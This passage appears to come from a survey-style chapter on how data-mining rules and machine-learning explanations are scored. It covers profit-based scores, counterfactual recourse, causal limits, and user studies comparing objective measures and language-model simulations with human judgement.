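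Unexpectedness and actionability are independent only in the sense that neither guarantees the other. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin believe, though they give no supporting data, that most unexpected patterns are actionable and most actionable patterns are unexpected. If they are right, a program with no information about the user's options could still identify actionable findings fairly well by ranking them by unexpectedness.

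### Putting a price on a finding

KEFIR, the system that looked for deviations in healthcare data, scored findings by the money that a corrective action would save. As Silberschatz and Tuzhilin describe it, the designers sorted possible findings into types in advance and linked each type to actions that usually bring the abnormal figure back to normal. An expert estimated each action's chance of success. For a new finding, the program chose the matching action with the best chance and calculated:

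Estimated benefit = cost of letting the deviation continue × chance that the action succeeds

KDnuggets' *Overview Report*, a sample of KEFIR's output from 1995, lists five findings about one group of insured people:

| What rose | Rise | Extra cost if the trend continues | Chance of success | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay, all inpatients | 45.7% | $2.3 million | 30% | $699,000 |
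| Length of stay, mental health | 657.9% | $632,000 | 80% | $505,000 |
| Length of stay, high-cost admissions | 93.6% | $956,000 | 40% | $383,000 |
| Rate of high-cost admissions | 34.3% | $505,000 | 50% | $253,000 |
| Payments per person, high-cost behavioural admissions | 1,248.9% | $282,000 | 60% | $169,000 |

The largest relative rise has the smallest projected saving, because payments per person went up only from $4 to $58. Someone who ranked these findings by their relative change from the previous year would have started with the least valuable one.

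The dollar figures are less reliable than they look. The extra $2.3 million for inpatients is more than half of the $4.1 million the whole group spent on medical care in 1993, so extending the trend for another year probably exaggerates the cost. An expert estimated the chances of success in round numbers. A long mental health stay presumably also counts towards the average for all inpatients, so the savings overlap and a manager couldn't add them up. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin object that the method is specific to its field. It works only where every finding is a deviation from a norm and someone can list the suitable actions beforehand.

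Shops can use profit directly to measure how useful a rule is. *Profit Mining*, by Wang, Zhou and Han, studies rules that recommend a product and a price to customers based on what else they are buying. A rule's profit is the total it would have earned on past transactions. Dividing this by the number of transactions that meet the rule's condition gives the profit per recommendation, which also reflects how often customers accept.

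Suppose that of 100 customers who buy perfume, 40 also buy a lipstick that earns the shop $5, 10 buy a scarf that earns $30 and one buys a diamond that earns $150. The profit per recommendation is $2.00 for the lipstick, $3.00 for the scarf and $1.50 for the diamond. The lipstick has the highest confidence and the diamond has the highest profit per sale, but the shop earns most by recommending the scarf.

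The same arithmetic can reverse the order of the lender's two rules. Suppose the lender currently accepts everyone, loses $5,000 on each default and earns $3,000 on each loan that a customer repays. It could use either rule to refuse all the applicants the rule covers:

- Rule 1 (missed payments): 80 × $5,000 − 20 × $3,000 = $340,000
- Rule 2 (large loans): 200 × $5,000 − 200 × $3,000 = $400,000

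Rule 2 has a lift of 1.67, against 2.67 for rule 1, but it is worth $60,000 more. If each repaid loan earned $4,000, rule 1 would be worth $320,000 and rule 2 $200,000. Rule 2 is worth more only if a default costs more than one and a half times what a repaid loan earns, and the user can't work out that ratio from the counts behind the two rules.

The value of a rule also depends on what the lender already does. Suppose 60 of the applicants with missed payments also want large loans, and 50 of those 60 default. If the lender already refuses everyone with missed payments, rule 2 covers only 340 more applicants, of whom 150 default, and adds $180,000 instead of $400,000. If the lender already refuses all large loans, rule 2 adds nothing, although it is just as accurate.

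### Moving a customer to a better class

Refusing an applicant takes the classifier's output as given. Businesses often want to change the customer's behaviour instead, for example by persuading someone who is about to leave to stay. Ling, Chen and colleagues, in *Mining Optimal Actions for Profitable CRM* (customer relationship management), use a decision tree for this. Each endpoint of the tree has a probability that customers there will stay loyal. For each customer, the program considers every other endpoint and calculates:

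Net profit = profit from a loyal customer × gain in probability − cost of the changes needed

Their example is Jack, a bank customer with a low service level and a low mortgage rate. His endpoint gives him a 20% chance of staying, and he would be worth $1,000 to the bank if he were certain to stay. Raising his service level costs $200 and moves him to an endpoint with an 80% chance, for a net profit of $1,000 × 0.6 − $200 = $400. Raising both his service level and his mortgage rate costs $250 and moves him to an endpoint with a 50% chance, for a net profit of $50. The endpoint with the highest chance of staying, 90%, is for women, so the bank can't move him there.

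Experts have to supply the cost of changing each attribute. Ling and colleagues call attributes such as sex "hard" and have users enter a huge cost for changing them, which stops the program from suggesting it. Costs can also differ by direction, so a bank can allow a change from low to high service but rule out the reverse. Because hard attributes can block every profitable change, the program builds several trees with different subsets of them and takes the best suggestion for each customer. This often doubled the total net profit compared with a single tree.

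This score applies to one action for one customer, unlike lift or even KEFIR's estimated benefit. The same tree can therefore contain a valuable suggestion for Jack but none for his neighbour.

### Counterfactuals and recourse

The applicant may also want to know what to change to get a different decision, which a counterfactual can show. Lučić (2022), in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, looks for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, using a method that finds closer counterfactuals for ensembles of decision trees than earlier methods did. But a close counterfactual may be impossible to act on, for example if it requires the applicant to be a year younger.

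Recourse is advice that the person can actually carry out, such as raising their income by 10% and asking for a loan 3% smaller. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, list four requirements:

- **Validity:** the change reverses the classifier's decision. As a score, this is the share of people for whom the advice would work.
- **Cost:** the change takes as little effort as possible. Researchers usually approximate effort by the distance between the old and new values.
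- **Feasibility:** the advice involves only changes that are realistic to make.
- **Plausibility:** the resulting profile resembles those of real people. Budde and colleagues check whether it is at least as likely, given the data, as the person's current profile.

Budde and colleagues point out that most methods define feasibility the same way for everyone. A typical system rules out changes to age or race but assumes that anyone can earn more. Budde and colleagues would first ask people which features they can't change and how hard it would be to change the others, then weight each change by its difficulty. For example, an applicant might win approval by raising their income by 0.2 units or reducing the loan by 0.3 units, on a scale that makes the two comparable. Without weights, the method would recommend raising income because that change is smaller. If the applicant finds income four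 times as hard to change as the loan, the weighted changes are 0.8 and 0.3, and reducing the loan becomes the better advice.

The advice should also account for changes that cause other changes. Someone whose income rises will probably save more too, so telling them to raise both may overstate the effort they need to make.

Budde and colleagues tested what happens when people can change fewer features. Their loan data was simulated from real German credit records, with four features that people can generally change: income, savings, loan length, and loan amount. One method searched exhaustively and accepted only plausible profiles. The other used a neural network, which is much faster but encourages plausible profiles without requiring them.

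| Features the person can change | Exhaustive search: decision reversed | Neural network: decision reversed | Neural network: plausible profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99.1% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

The network finds valid profiles for nearly everyone who can change two features, but about half of those profiles are implausible, and the exhaustive search finds nothing acceptable for almost half of these people. The average cost obscures this problem even more than validity does, because it leaves out everyone who received no valid advice. In the exhaustive search, it rose only from 0.057 to 0.077 as the number of features people could change fell from four to one.

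The researchers had no data on what real applicants can change, so they chose each simulated person's changeable features at random. The percentages therefore don't estimate how many real applicants cannot reverse a refusal, but they show that a recourse score can be misleading if it assumes everyone has the same options. Budde and colleagues also found that ignoring individual limits can hide differences between social groups.

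### Whether people can use the advice

These scores all come from calculations. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) instead tested counterfactuals with people who had little knowledge of AI, using a chatbot built around a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease risk. The chatbot generates counterfactuals using only health factors that patients can change, has a language model check that the advice is practical, and turns the advice into steps with reasons. Users can reject a step as impractical and ask for another.

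The 34 participants took the role of a patient and attempted three tasks. The main task was to find a way to reduce a sample patient's risk, and 32 participants (94%) succeeded, taking about three minutes on average. Slightly fewer succeeded at identifying what had raised the risk (82%) and at checking the effect of a particular change, such as drinking less alcohol (88%). Participants then rated on a five-point scale how much the chatbot helped them find clear, feasible actions.

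Participants who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher on the tasks than novices (p = .006). They also rated actionability higher, but not significantly (p = .087). With only 14 novices and 20 experienced users, this is weak evidence that task scores and ratings give different results. We also can't tell from a group comparison whether the individuals who scored well also felt able to act.

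There are also reasons to be cautious about the high success rates. No group received counterfactuals without the chatbot, so we can't tell how much the chatbot contributed. Participants had to find a change on a screen, which is much easier than making a change such as giving up alcohol. Novices may also have accepted the advice too readily. Only 29% of them used the charts to check it, compared with 65% of the experienced users, although the two groups reported similar levels of trust.

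In a user study of explanations for forecast errors, Lučić similarly tested whether people could interpret and act on the explanations, and asked separately about their attitudes. This is sensible because an applicant can find the right change and still feel unable to make it, or may wrongly feel sure of what to do and spend a year paying off the wrong debt.

### When the output changes but the outcome doesn't

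One participant in the chatbot experiment described discussing ways to improve their walking to reduce the risk of heart disease. People with heart disease often have trouble walking, so a classifier can use that difficulty to predict the disease. But if the disease causes the trouble walking, a walking aid might lower the predicted risk without improving the heart's health.

The main objection to using a classifier to choose actions is that it learns which features go together with an outcome, and it can predict well even if none of them cause that outcome. *Causality-based Cost-effective Action Mining* (Shamsinejadbabaki, Saraee and Blockeel, 2013) gives the example of a model that accurately predicts the temperature from how much ice cream people eat. A program using that model to find ways to raise the temperature would mistakenly recommend promoting ice cream.

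Methods like Ling and colleagues' assume that changing one attribute doesn't change the others, and that every attribute in the tree affects the outcome exactly as the tree predicts. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that their suggestions reflect correlations and say that experts should review them first. The $400 estimate for Jack is good only if better service makes customers loyal. If the bank mostly gives better service to customers who were already loyal, it could spend the $200 and still lose him.

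The lender could make the same mistake with rule 1. Suppose it spends $200 per person to cover instalments that 100 struggling customers would otherwise miss, so that they have clean records when they apply for their next loans. Applicants with missed payments default 80% of the time and the rest 24% of the time, so the lender expects about 56 fewer defaults. Each default avoided is worth $8,000 (the $5,000 the lender doesn't lose plus the $3,000 it earns), so it expects a net profit of about $424,000.

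But if unstable incomes cause both the missed payments and the defaults, 80 of the 100 will still default. The lender will have wasted $20,000 on the scheme. If it relies on rule 1, it will lend to all 100 people because their records no longer meet the rule's condition. It will then lose another $340,000.

The earlier calculation for refusing applicants doesn't have this weakness. An applicant who gets no loan can't default on it, so the lender only needs the rule to hold for new applicants, whatever causes the defaults. To change how likely someone is to repay, the lender would also need to know the cause.

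Recourse falls somewhere in between, because its immediate aim is to change the decision. An applicant who wants the loan needs to know only how the classifier will respond. All 100 customers in the example would count as successes by the standard of validity, even though 80 would later default, which would probably hurt them as well as the lender. Budde and colleagues use a causal model of how an applicant's features affect one another, but they still judge success by the classifier's output. They also assume that the classifier stays fixed, but a lender would have good reason to retrain it after 80 defaults, and the advice might then stop working.

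The most direct way to find out whether an action affects the outcome itself is to try it on some randomly chosen people and compare them with the rest. Ling and colleagues report that their software substantially increased customers' spending compared with a control group, but they give no figures and don't say how they chose the group.

When experiments are impractical, researchers can try to work out the causes from existing data. Shamsinejadbabaki and colleagues first learn a causal network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then use it to look for the most profitable action. In their experiments, this did much better than a tree-based method of the same type as Ling and colleagues'. But data alone rarely settle the direction of every arrow, so the program chooses actions from a partly finished diagram, and someone who knows the field still needs to check its advice.

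### Acting on the model

Developers can also use a finding to change the classifier. If an explanation shows that the lender's network relies on payments that one branch recorded wrongly, the developers can correct the records and retrain the network. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that research on explaining neural networks should be actionable, meaning that it leads people to decisions that they would not otherwise have made and that serve some purpose beyond explaining models.

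Orgad and colleagues grade actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify an action, from a vague remark that the work "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well they have tested whether the action helps. Orgad and colleagues give an example of a tested action from Agia and colleagues, who identified which demonstrations harmed a robot's learning. Training without those demonstrations matched or beat the best previous results with only 33% of the original data.

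They also want researchers to compare actions based on explanations with simpler alternatives. Researchers often compare explanation methods only with one another, which can make a weak method look useful. On a benchmark called AxBench, prompting and further training often controlled language models better than methods based on the models' internal workings. An explanation that leads to a successful change may therefore have little practical value if a developer could have got the same result by rewording the prompt. The change should also leave unrelated behaviour intact.

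Causal claims are easier to test here than in the lender's case. A developer can alter one part of a network, rerun it on the same inputs and see what changes, while a bank can't replay Jack's year with better service. But this tests only the network's behaviour. Retraining the lender's network on corrected records may well change whom it refuses, but the lender won't know whether it loses less money until the loans fall due.

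Orgad and colleagues discuss an objection from David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They agree that some work has to come before any application. In 2021, for example, Geva and colleagues described how certain layers of a language model act as a memory, but they didn't propose a use for the finding. It would have scored low on actionability at the time, yet other researchers later used it to edit what a model has stored without fully retraining it.

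## Whether objective scores predict what people value and understand

Researchers who propose a new rule measure or explanation method usually report objective scores and leave users out. The case for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Users are costly to ask.
2. Objective scores track what users would say about a finding, or what they would manage to do with an explanation.
3. Researchers can therefore rely on the scores instead of asking users.

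The difficulty of running a user study depends on who the users are. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, put the cost of testing one explanation method on one task with lay people at about $50. Baer and colleagues paid their 200 participants £3 each, or £600 in total. Experts are much harder to recruit. Carvalho and colleagues found only one expert for each of their eight data sets, and one data set produced 20,253 rules, far too many for its expert to read.

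The claim that objective scores track users' responses has to be tested, and it may hold only in some cases. A score might be good at removing worthless rules but bad at ranking the rest, or match one expert's interests but not another's.

### Rule scores and experts' interest

In *Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures with a Clinical Dataset on Hepatitis*, Ohsaki, Kitaguchi and colleagues (2004) compared 39 objective measures with the judgements of one medical expert. They distinguish subjective measures, which use only what a person stated beforehand, from the interest the person feels on reading a rule. That interest also depends on the person's experience and on the rules they have just read.

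The expert labelled each rule "especially interesting", "interesting", "not understandable" or "not interesting". A few rules suggested the hypothesis that the level of a certain liver enzyme rises and falls over about three years, which contradicted medical common sense. The researchers then searched the data again, and a few of the new rules supported the hypothesis.

Ohsaki and colleagues compared each measure with the expert by sorting the rules by the measure's scores and giving each label to as many rules as the expert had. In the first round, for example, the expert had called three rules especially interesting and nine interesting, so each measure's top three rules got the first label and the next nine got the second. They then ranked the measures by how well these labels matched the expert's.

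Recall, the share of a class that a rule covers, ranked first in the first round and ninth in the second. The lender's rule 1 has a recall of 27% and rule 2 has a recall of 67%. Confidence fell from 19th to 37th, while a measure called credibility rose from 34th to first. Six of the 39 measures did well in both rounds, including recall and peculiarity, which is high for rules whose conditions differ from those of the other rules. If the rankings had been random, perhaps two to four measures would have done well in both. Six is somewhat more than that, but several of the six use the same counts, so their results are not independent.

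The expert had no hypothesis in the first round but had one to check in the second, which may be why the rankings changed. A follow-up on meningitis and hepatitis, *Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures in Medical Knowledge Discovery in Databases* (2007), also found that the measures' performance depended on how certain the expert's hypothesis was. It recommends five of 40 measures as reasonably stable. Peculiarity is the only measure on both this list and the 2004 list, although both also include a version of the chi-square statistic.

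Carvalho and colleagues tested fewer measures on more kinds of data. They ranked all the rules from each data set by 11 measures and averaged the ranks. The expert saw nine rules: the three with the best average rank, three from the middle and the three with the worst. The expert rated a rule 1 if they already knew the relationship, 2 if the rule added a little, and 3 if it was new, so the ratings measured novelty more than usefulness.

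The table gives the correlations for five of the measures. A positive correlation means the expert was more interested in the rules that the measure ranked higher.

| Data set | Phi | Lift | Leverage | Cosine | Attribute surprisingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission exam, computer science | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Admission exam, information management | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
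| Computer science students' registration | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Intensive care patients | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.42 |
| Researchers' productivity | 0.48 | −0.28 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Census, Curitiba | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.63 |
| Census, Londrina | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.19 | −0.37 | −0.59 |
| Census, Rio Branco | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.55 | −0.79 | 0.10 |

Of the 88 combinations of measure and data set, 31 (35%) had a correlation of at least 0.6, which Carvalho and colleagues call strong. The three data sets about students accounted for 26 of these. In each of the other five data sets, only one measure reached 0.6, and it was usually a different measure each time. Selecting rules with the wrong measure could be worse than selecting them at random. In the Rio Branco data, for example, the expert tended to prefer the rules that cosine ranked lowest.

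Phi had the best average rank, but most of the other measures were not significantly worse, and only attribute surprisingness, which came last, clearly was. The comparison may be slightly unfair to attribute surprisingness. The rules shown to the expert were chosen by their average rank across the 11 measures, and eight of those measures use only the counts behind a rule, so the choice mostly reflected those eight.

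Nine rules are too few to estimate a correlation well. If the observed correlation is 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. A measure unrelated to the expert's interest would reach 0.6 by chance about 4% of the time, so chance alone would produce two or three strong correlations among the 55 from the five weaker data sets. There were five. One of them is a perfect correlation for information change, but only two of the nine rules had a score. Any two rules with different scores and different ratings correlate perfectly, either positively or negatively.

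The results for the student data are too strong to be luck. But each data set had a different expert, so we can't tell whether the measures failed elsewhere because of the data or the expert. The experts on the other data may have already known the strongest patterns, which would make rules with a high phi less interesting to them than to someone who had never noticed those patterns.

The correlations might also be weaker in ordinary use. Carvalho and colleagues chose rules from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, whereas an analyst usually chooses among many rules with similar scores.

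Anyone who wants to rely on a measure can run a similar check with their own expert. Twenty rules would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.6, and 85 would usually be enough for 0.3. Rating 85 rules at ten seconds each takes about 15 minutes.

### Predicting one expert from many scores

Ohsaki and colleagues noticed that different measures were accurate for different rules, and suggested combining them. *Evaluating Learning Algorithms to Support Human Rule Evaluation*, by Abe, Tsumoto and colleagues, combined them by training a classifier to predict a medical expert's label for each rule from the rule's 39 objective scores. The expert had labelled 244 rules about diagnosing meningitis: 48 as interesting, 187 as not interesting and nine as not understandable.

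They tested five learning methods by leaving out each rule in turn, training on the other rules, and predicting the left-out rule's label. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Method | Accuracy | Rules it called interesting | How many of those the expert found interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not interesting" | 76.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Best single score | 75.8% | 35 | 13 |
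| Neural network | 77.5% | 38 | 19 |
| Decision tree | 79.1% | 22 | 14 |
| Linear regressions | 80.3% | 28 | 17 |
| Support vector machine | 81.6% | 25 | 17 |

The accuracies are only slightly higher than those of a program that calls every rule uninteresting, but the predictions are more useful than this suggests. An expert who read the 25 rules chosen by the support vector machine would find 17 interesting ones, compared with about five in 25 rules picked at random. However, the expert would miss the other 31 interesting rules. This would suit an analyst who has time for only 25 rules, but not a doctor worried about overlooking one important finding.

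Abe and colleagues also report that the support vector machine, trained on a tenth of the rules, reached over 95% of its full accuracy. This result is not very impressive, because always answering "not interesting" reaches 94% of that full accuracy.

The method was less reliable on hepatitis data. In *Evaluating Learning Algorithms Composed by a Constructive Meta-Learning Scheme*, Abe and colleagues applied nine learning methods to four sets of 21 to 32 rules that another expert had labelled. On two sets, all nine methods were less accurate than always giving the most common label. On a third, all nine were more accurate than that baseline, with the best reaching 81% against the baseline's 57%, and results on the fourth were mixed. They think the methods failed on two sets because the expert had no settled criterion for judging those rules. This would fit the 2007 finding about uncertain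 hypotheses, but with so few rules per set, the methods might have failed even if the expert had had one.

Even when a classifier trained on an expert's labels can predict that expert's judgments from objective scores, researchers still need the expert. The classifier gives different results for different experts, so its predictions are a subjective measure in the data miners' sense, even though all its inputs are objective. It reduces the number of rules the expert has to read, but someone still has to label the first batch and check whether the expert's interests have changed since.

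### Heatmap scores and human performance

The evidence on explanations mostly concerns heatmaps, such as saliency maps. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others also saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

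The researchers scored the heatmaps by how well they matched a box people had drawn around the object, using intersection over union and two related scores. For one heatmap method on photographs of many kinds of objects and animals, the three scores correlated at 0.15 to 0.22 with participants' accuracy. For the other method, and for both methods on photographs of dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

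Participants often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see the object. In the first set of photographs, some participants saw a heatmap from a program that highlights whatever is most conspicuous and has nothing to do with the classifier. They were right 72.1% of the time, not significantly different from the 72.6% and 73.9% for the real heatmaps. The similar photographs helped most (76.1%). With dog breeds, no explanation improved on showing the confidence alone, and one kind of heatmap made people significantly less accurate.

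This does not show that fidelity is irrelevant. Comparing an explanation with a box drawn by people tests coherence, as Nauta and colleagues point out, and a correct explanation can fail that test. Some photographs may also have had as few as two viewers per heatmap, which would make the accuracy figures noisy and push correlations towards zero. Finally, the task was to catch the classifier's mistakes, which people can do without understanding how it works.

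Colin and colleagues tested understanding more directly, with forward simulation, and measured fidelity by deletion. They recruited 1,150 people for three tasks, each with its own classifier:

- telling wolves from huskies, where the classifier relied on the background;
- telling two families of leaves apart, which is hard for anyone but a botanist;
- telling two species of fox apart, where the classifier made many mistakes.

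Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. Some saw heatmaps while studying, from one of six methods, and a comparison group saw none. Because each person took part in only one condition, practice could not be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations, as it could in Hase and Bansal's experiment. The usefulness score is:

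Utility = accuracy of people who studied with explanations / accuracy of people who studied without them

For wolves and huskies, people who had studied with Grad-CAM, the best method, predicted 82% of the outputs correctly on average, compared with 62% for people without explanations, which gave Grad-CAM a utility of 1.34. The six methods' utility scores ranged from 1.06 to 1.34 on this task and from 1.05 to 1.13 on leaves. None helped with foxes, where the scores ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. Saliency was one of the two least useful methods for wolves and huskies but tied for the most useful on leaves, so even a ranking based on real users may not hold for another task.

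The relationship between fidelity and utility was weak and possibly negative, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful on the two tasks where heatmaps helped. Colin and colleagues suspected that faithful heatmaps might be too complicated to read, so they estimated each heatmap's complexity from how much a computer could compress it. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for wolves and huskies, but the results for leaves were inconclusive, and complexity did not explain why heatmaps failed to help with foxes.

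A different objective score better predicted how much the heatmaps helped. For each method, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a formula known to approximate human judgements of similarity. The more similar the regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped. This makes sense for the foxes, because a heatmap can show that the classifier used the ears, but not whether it used their shape, size or colour.

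This score is promising, but Colin and colleagues looked for a reason why the heatmaps failed only after seeing them fail, and they had only three tasks to test it on. The fidelity result is also based on few comparisons, with six methods per task, and the methods differ in appearance as well as fidelity. A faithful heatmap may be useless because it is speckled. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to change an explanation's fidelity while keeping its appearance the same.

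### Changing fidelity and nothing else

Baer and colleagues did this in their experiment with time-series charts. Earlier experiments had compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones and found that the wrong ones reduced people's performance. But those experiments measured how well people did a task with an AI's help, not how well they understood the AI. They also used only two levels of correctness, whereas real explanation methods are likely to differ by degrees.

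Each chart was a random line of 200 points with a feature 30 points long added to it. A bump meant class A, and a dip meant class B. The random line had bumps and dips of similar size, so participants needed the highlighting to find the one that counted. The highlighting showed where the feature was but not how it related to the class, so participants had to work out the rule during the practice trials. To reduce fidelity, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways without changing its appearance.

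| Overlap with the true feature | Average share of correct predictions | Standard deviation | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give a score of 50%. Fidelity clearly affected understanding, which fell significantly when overlap dropped from 100% to 70%, from 100% to 55% and from 85% to 70%. The change in understanding from 100% to 85% overlap was not significant, but its confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so a large loss is still possible. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

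Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make little difference. The levelling off may partly reflect the limits of the test, because participants were already close to guessing at 70% overlap and their accuracy could not fall much further. An easier task might show a steady decline over the same range.

Scores also varied widely between people. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many of the others scored close to chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Lower fidelity therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule.

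Perfect fidelity did not guarantee understanding either. Only 14 of the 51 people who saw fully correct highlighting named the right pattern afterwards. Of the 23 people in that group who predicted well, 12 named it, nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting, saying, for example, that the AI focused on the "hot areas". They may never have realised that they were supposed to look at the line underneath.

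Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. Averaged over the four groups, no rating had a correlation above 0.24 with the share of correct predictions. The ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, so people seem to have given an overall impression rather than five separate judgements. When the overlap was 55%, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the highlighting was fully correct.

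The ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with fully correct highlighting, and mostly at close to zero in the other groups. The near-zero correlations in the two lowest groups are not very informative, because there were hardly any real differences in understanding for the ratings to reflect. Accuracy in those groups had standard deviations of 13.1 and 12.5 points, and guessing on 20 trials would produce about 11 points by luck alone. The group with 85% overlap is better evidence that ratings can fail to track understanding, because its members differed more in accuracy and most of their ratings still didn't reflect it.

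This experiment is the best evidence that fidelity matters to understanding, but it doesn't validate the fidelity scores that researchers usually report. Baer and colleagues set the overlap themselves, whereas researchers can only estimate fidelity for a real neural network, for instance with a deletion test. A better deletion score would lead to better understanding only if it reflected a real gain in fidelity and people could use that gain. Colin and colleagues' results could be due to either condition not being met.

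The experiment also tested only one kind of explanation and one simple rule. Everyone saw some highlighting, so we don't know whether people with 55% overlap did worse than they would have with no explanation.

### Language models in place of participants

If objective scores are a poor substitute for people, a language model might be a better one. In automated simulation, the language model takes a forward simulation test with and without explanations. An explanation method's score is how much its explanations improve the language model's performance. A researcher can run thousands of these tests without recruiting participants.

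*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the language models use the explanations. It tested four models on text classifiers, such as one that identifies people's occupations from short biographies. The explanations were lists of concepts, scores for individual words, or reasons written in sentences. Explanations slightly improved the results of three models but worsened those of the fourth.

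The models could often do well without learning anything about the classifier. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier was right on half of the test inputs, so always giving the true class would score 50%. On several data sets, models scored over 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both.

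The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference to the score. In one test, the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation method described the concept for dentists with words like "dentistry" and "teeth", and another used "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty". Both methods had the same average score, 0.712. Explicitly telling the model to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most when classes such as anger and annoyance were hard to tell apart and the model's own knowledge of the task was less useful.

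One remedy is to hide the class names. For example, a researcher testing explanations of the lender's network could call its outputs "class 0" and "class 1". A language model then can't use what it knows about loans until it works out which class means default, so it has to study the examples and explanations.

Poché and colleagues found a flaw in this too. They created an explanation that gives only the real name of the class, which in the lender's case would mean saying that class 0 is "will default". It contains no information about how the network decides, but once the model has the meanings of the labels, it can go back to assessing applicants on its own. This explanation scored higher than every concept method they tested. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a synonym can also reveal the class.

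They recommend always including such an empty explanation in the comparison, since a method that can't beat it may only be leaking labels. They also suggest using more inputs that the classifier gets wrong, several language models, and tasks that the models can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

The models in these tests were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason step by step before answering. Larger models might use explanations better. They also store more information about most tasks, which would make it even easier for them to answer without using the explanations.

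People can take the same shortcut, as participants did when they recognised the objects in Nguyen and colleagues' photographs. It matters more whether language models rank explanations in the same order as people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares the results of five user studies with those of 14 models that accept both images and text, and finds that agreement varies with the model and the task. A good match in one study is therefore weak evidence that the same model can replace participants in another.

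*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' answers often match people's, but that models and people respond differently when a small change in wording alters the meaning. Counterfactual simulation relies on such changes. A language model could therefore match people well on forward simulation and still be a poor substitute for them on counterfactual tests.
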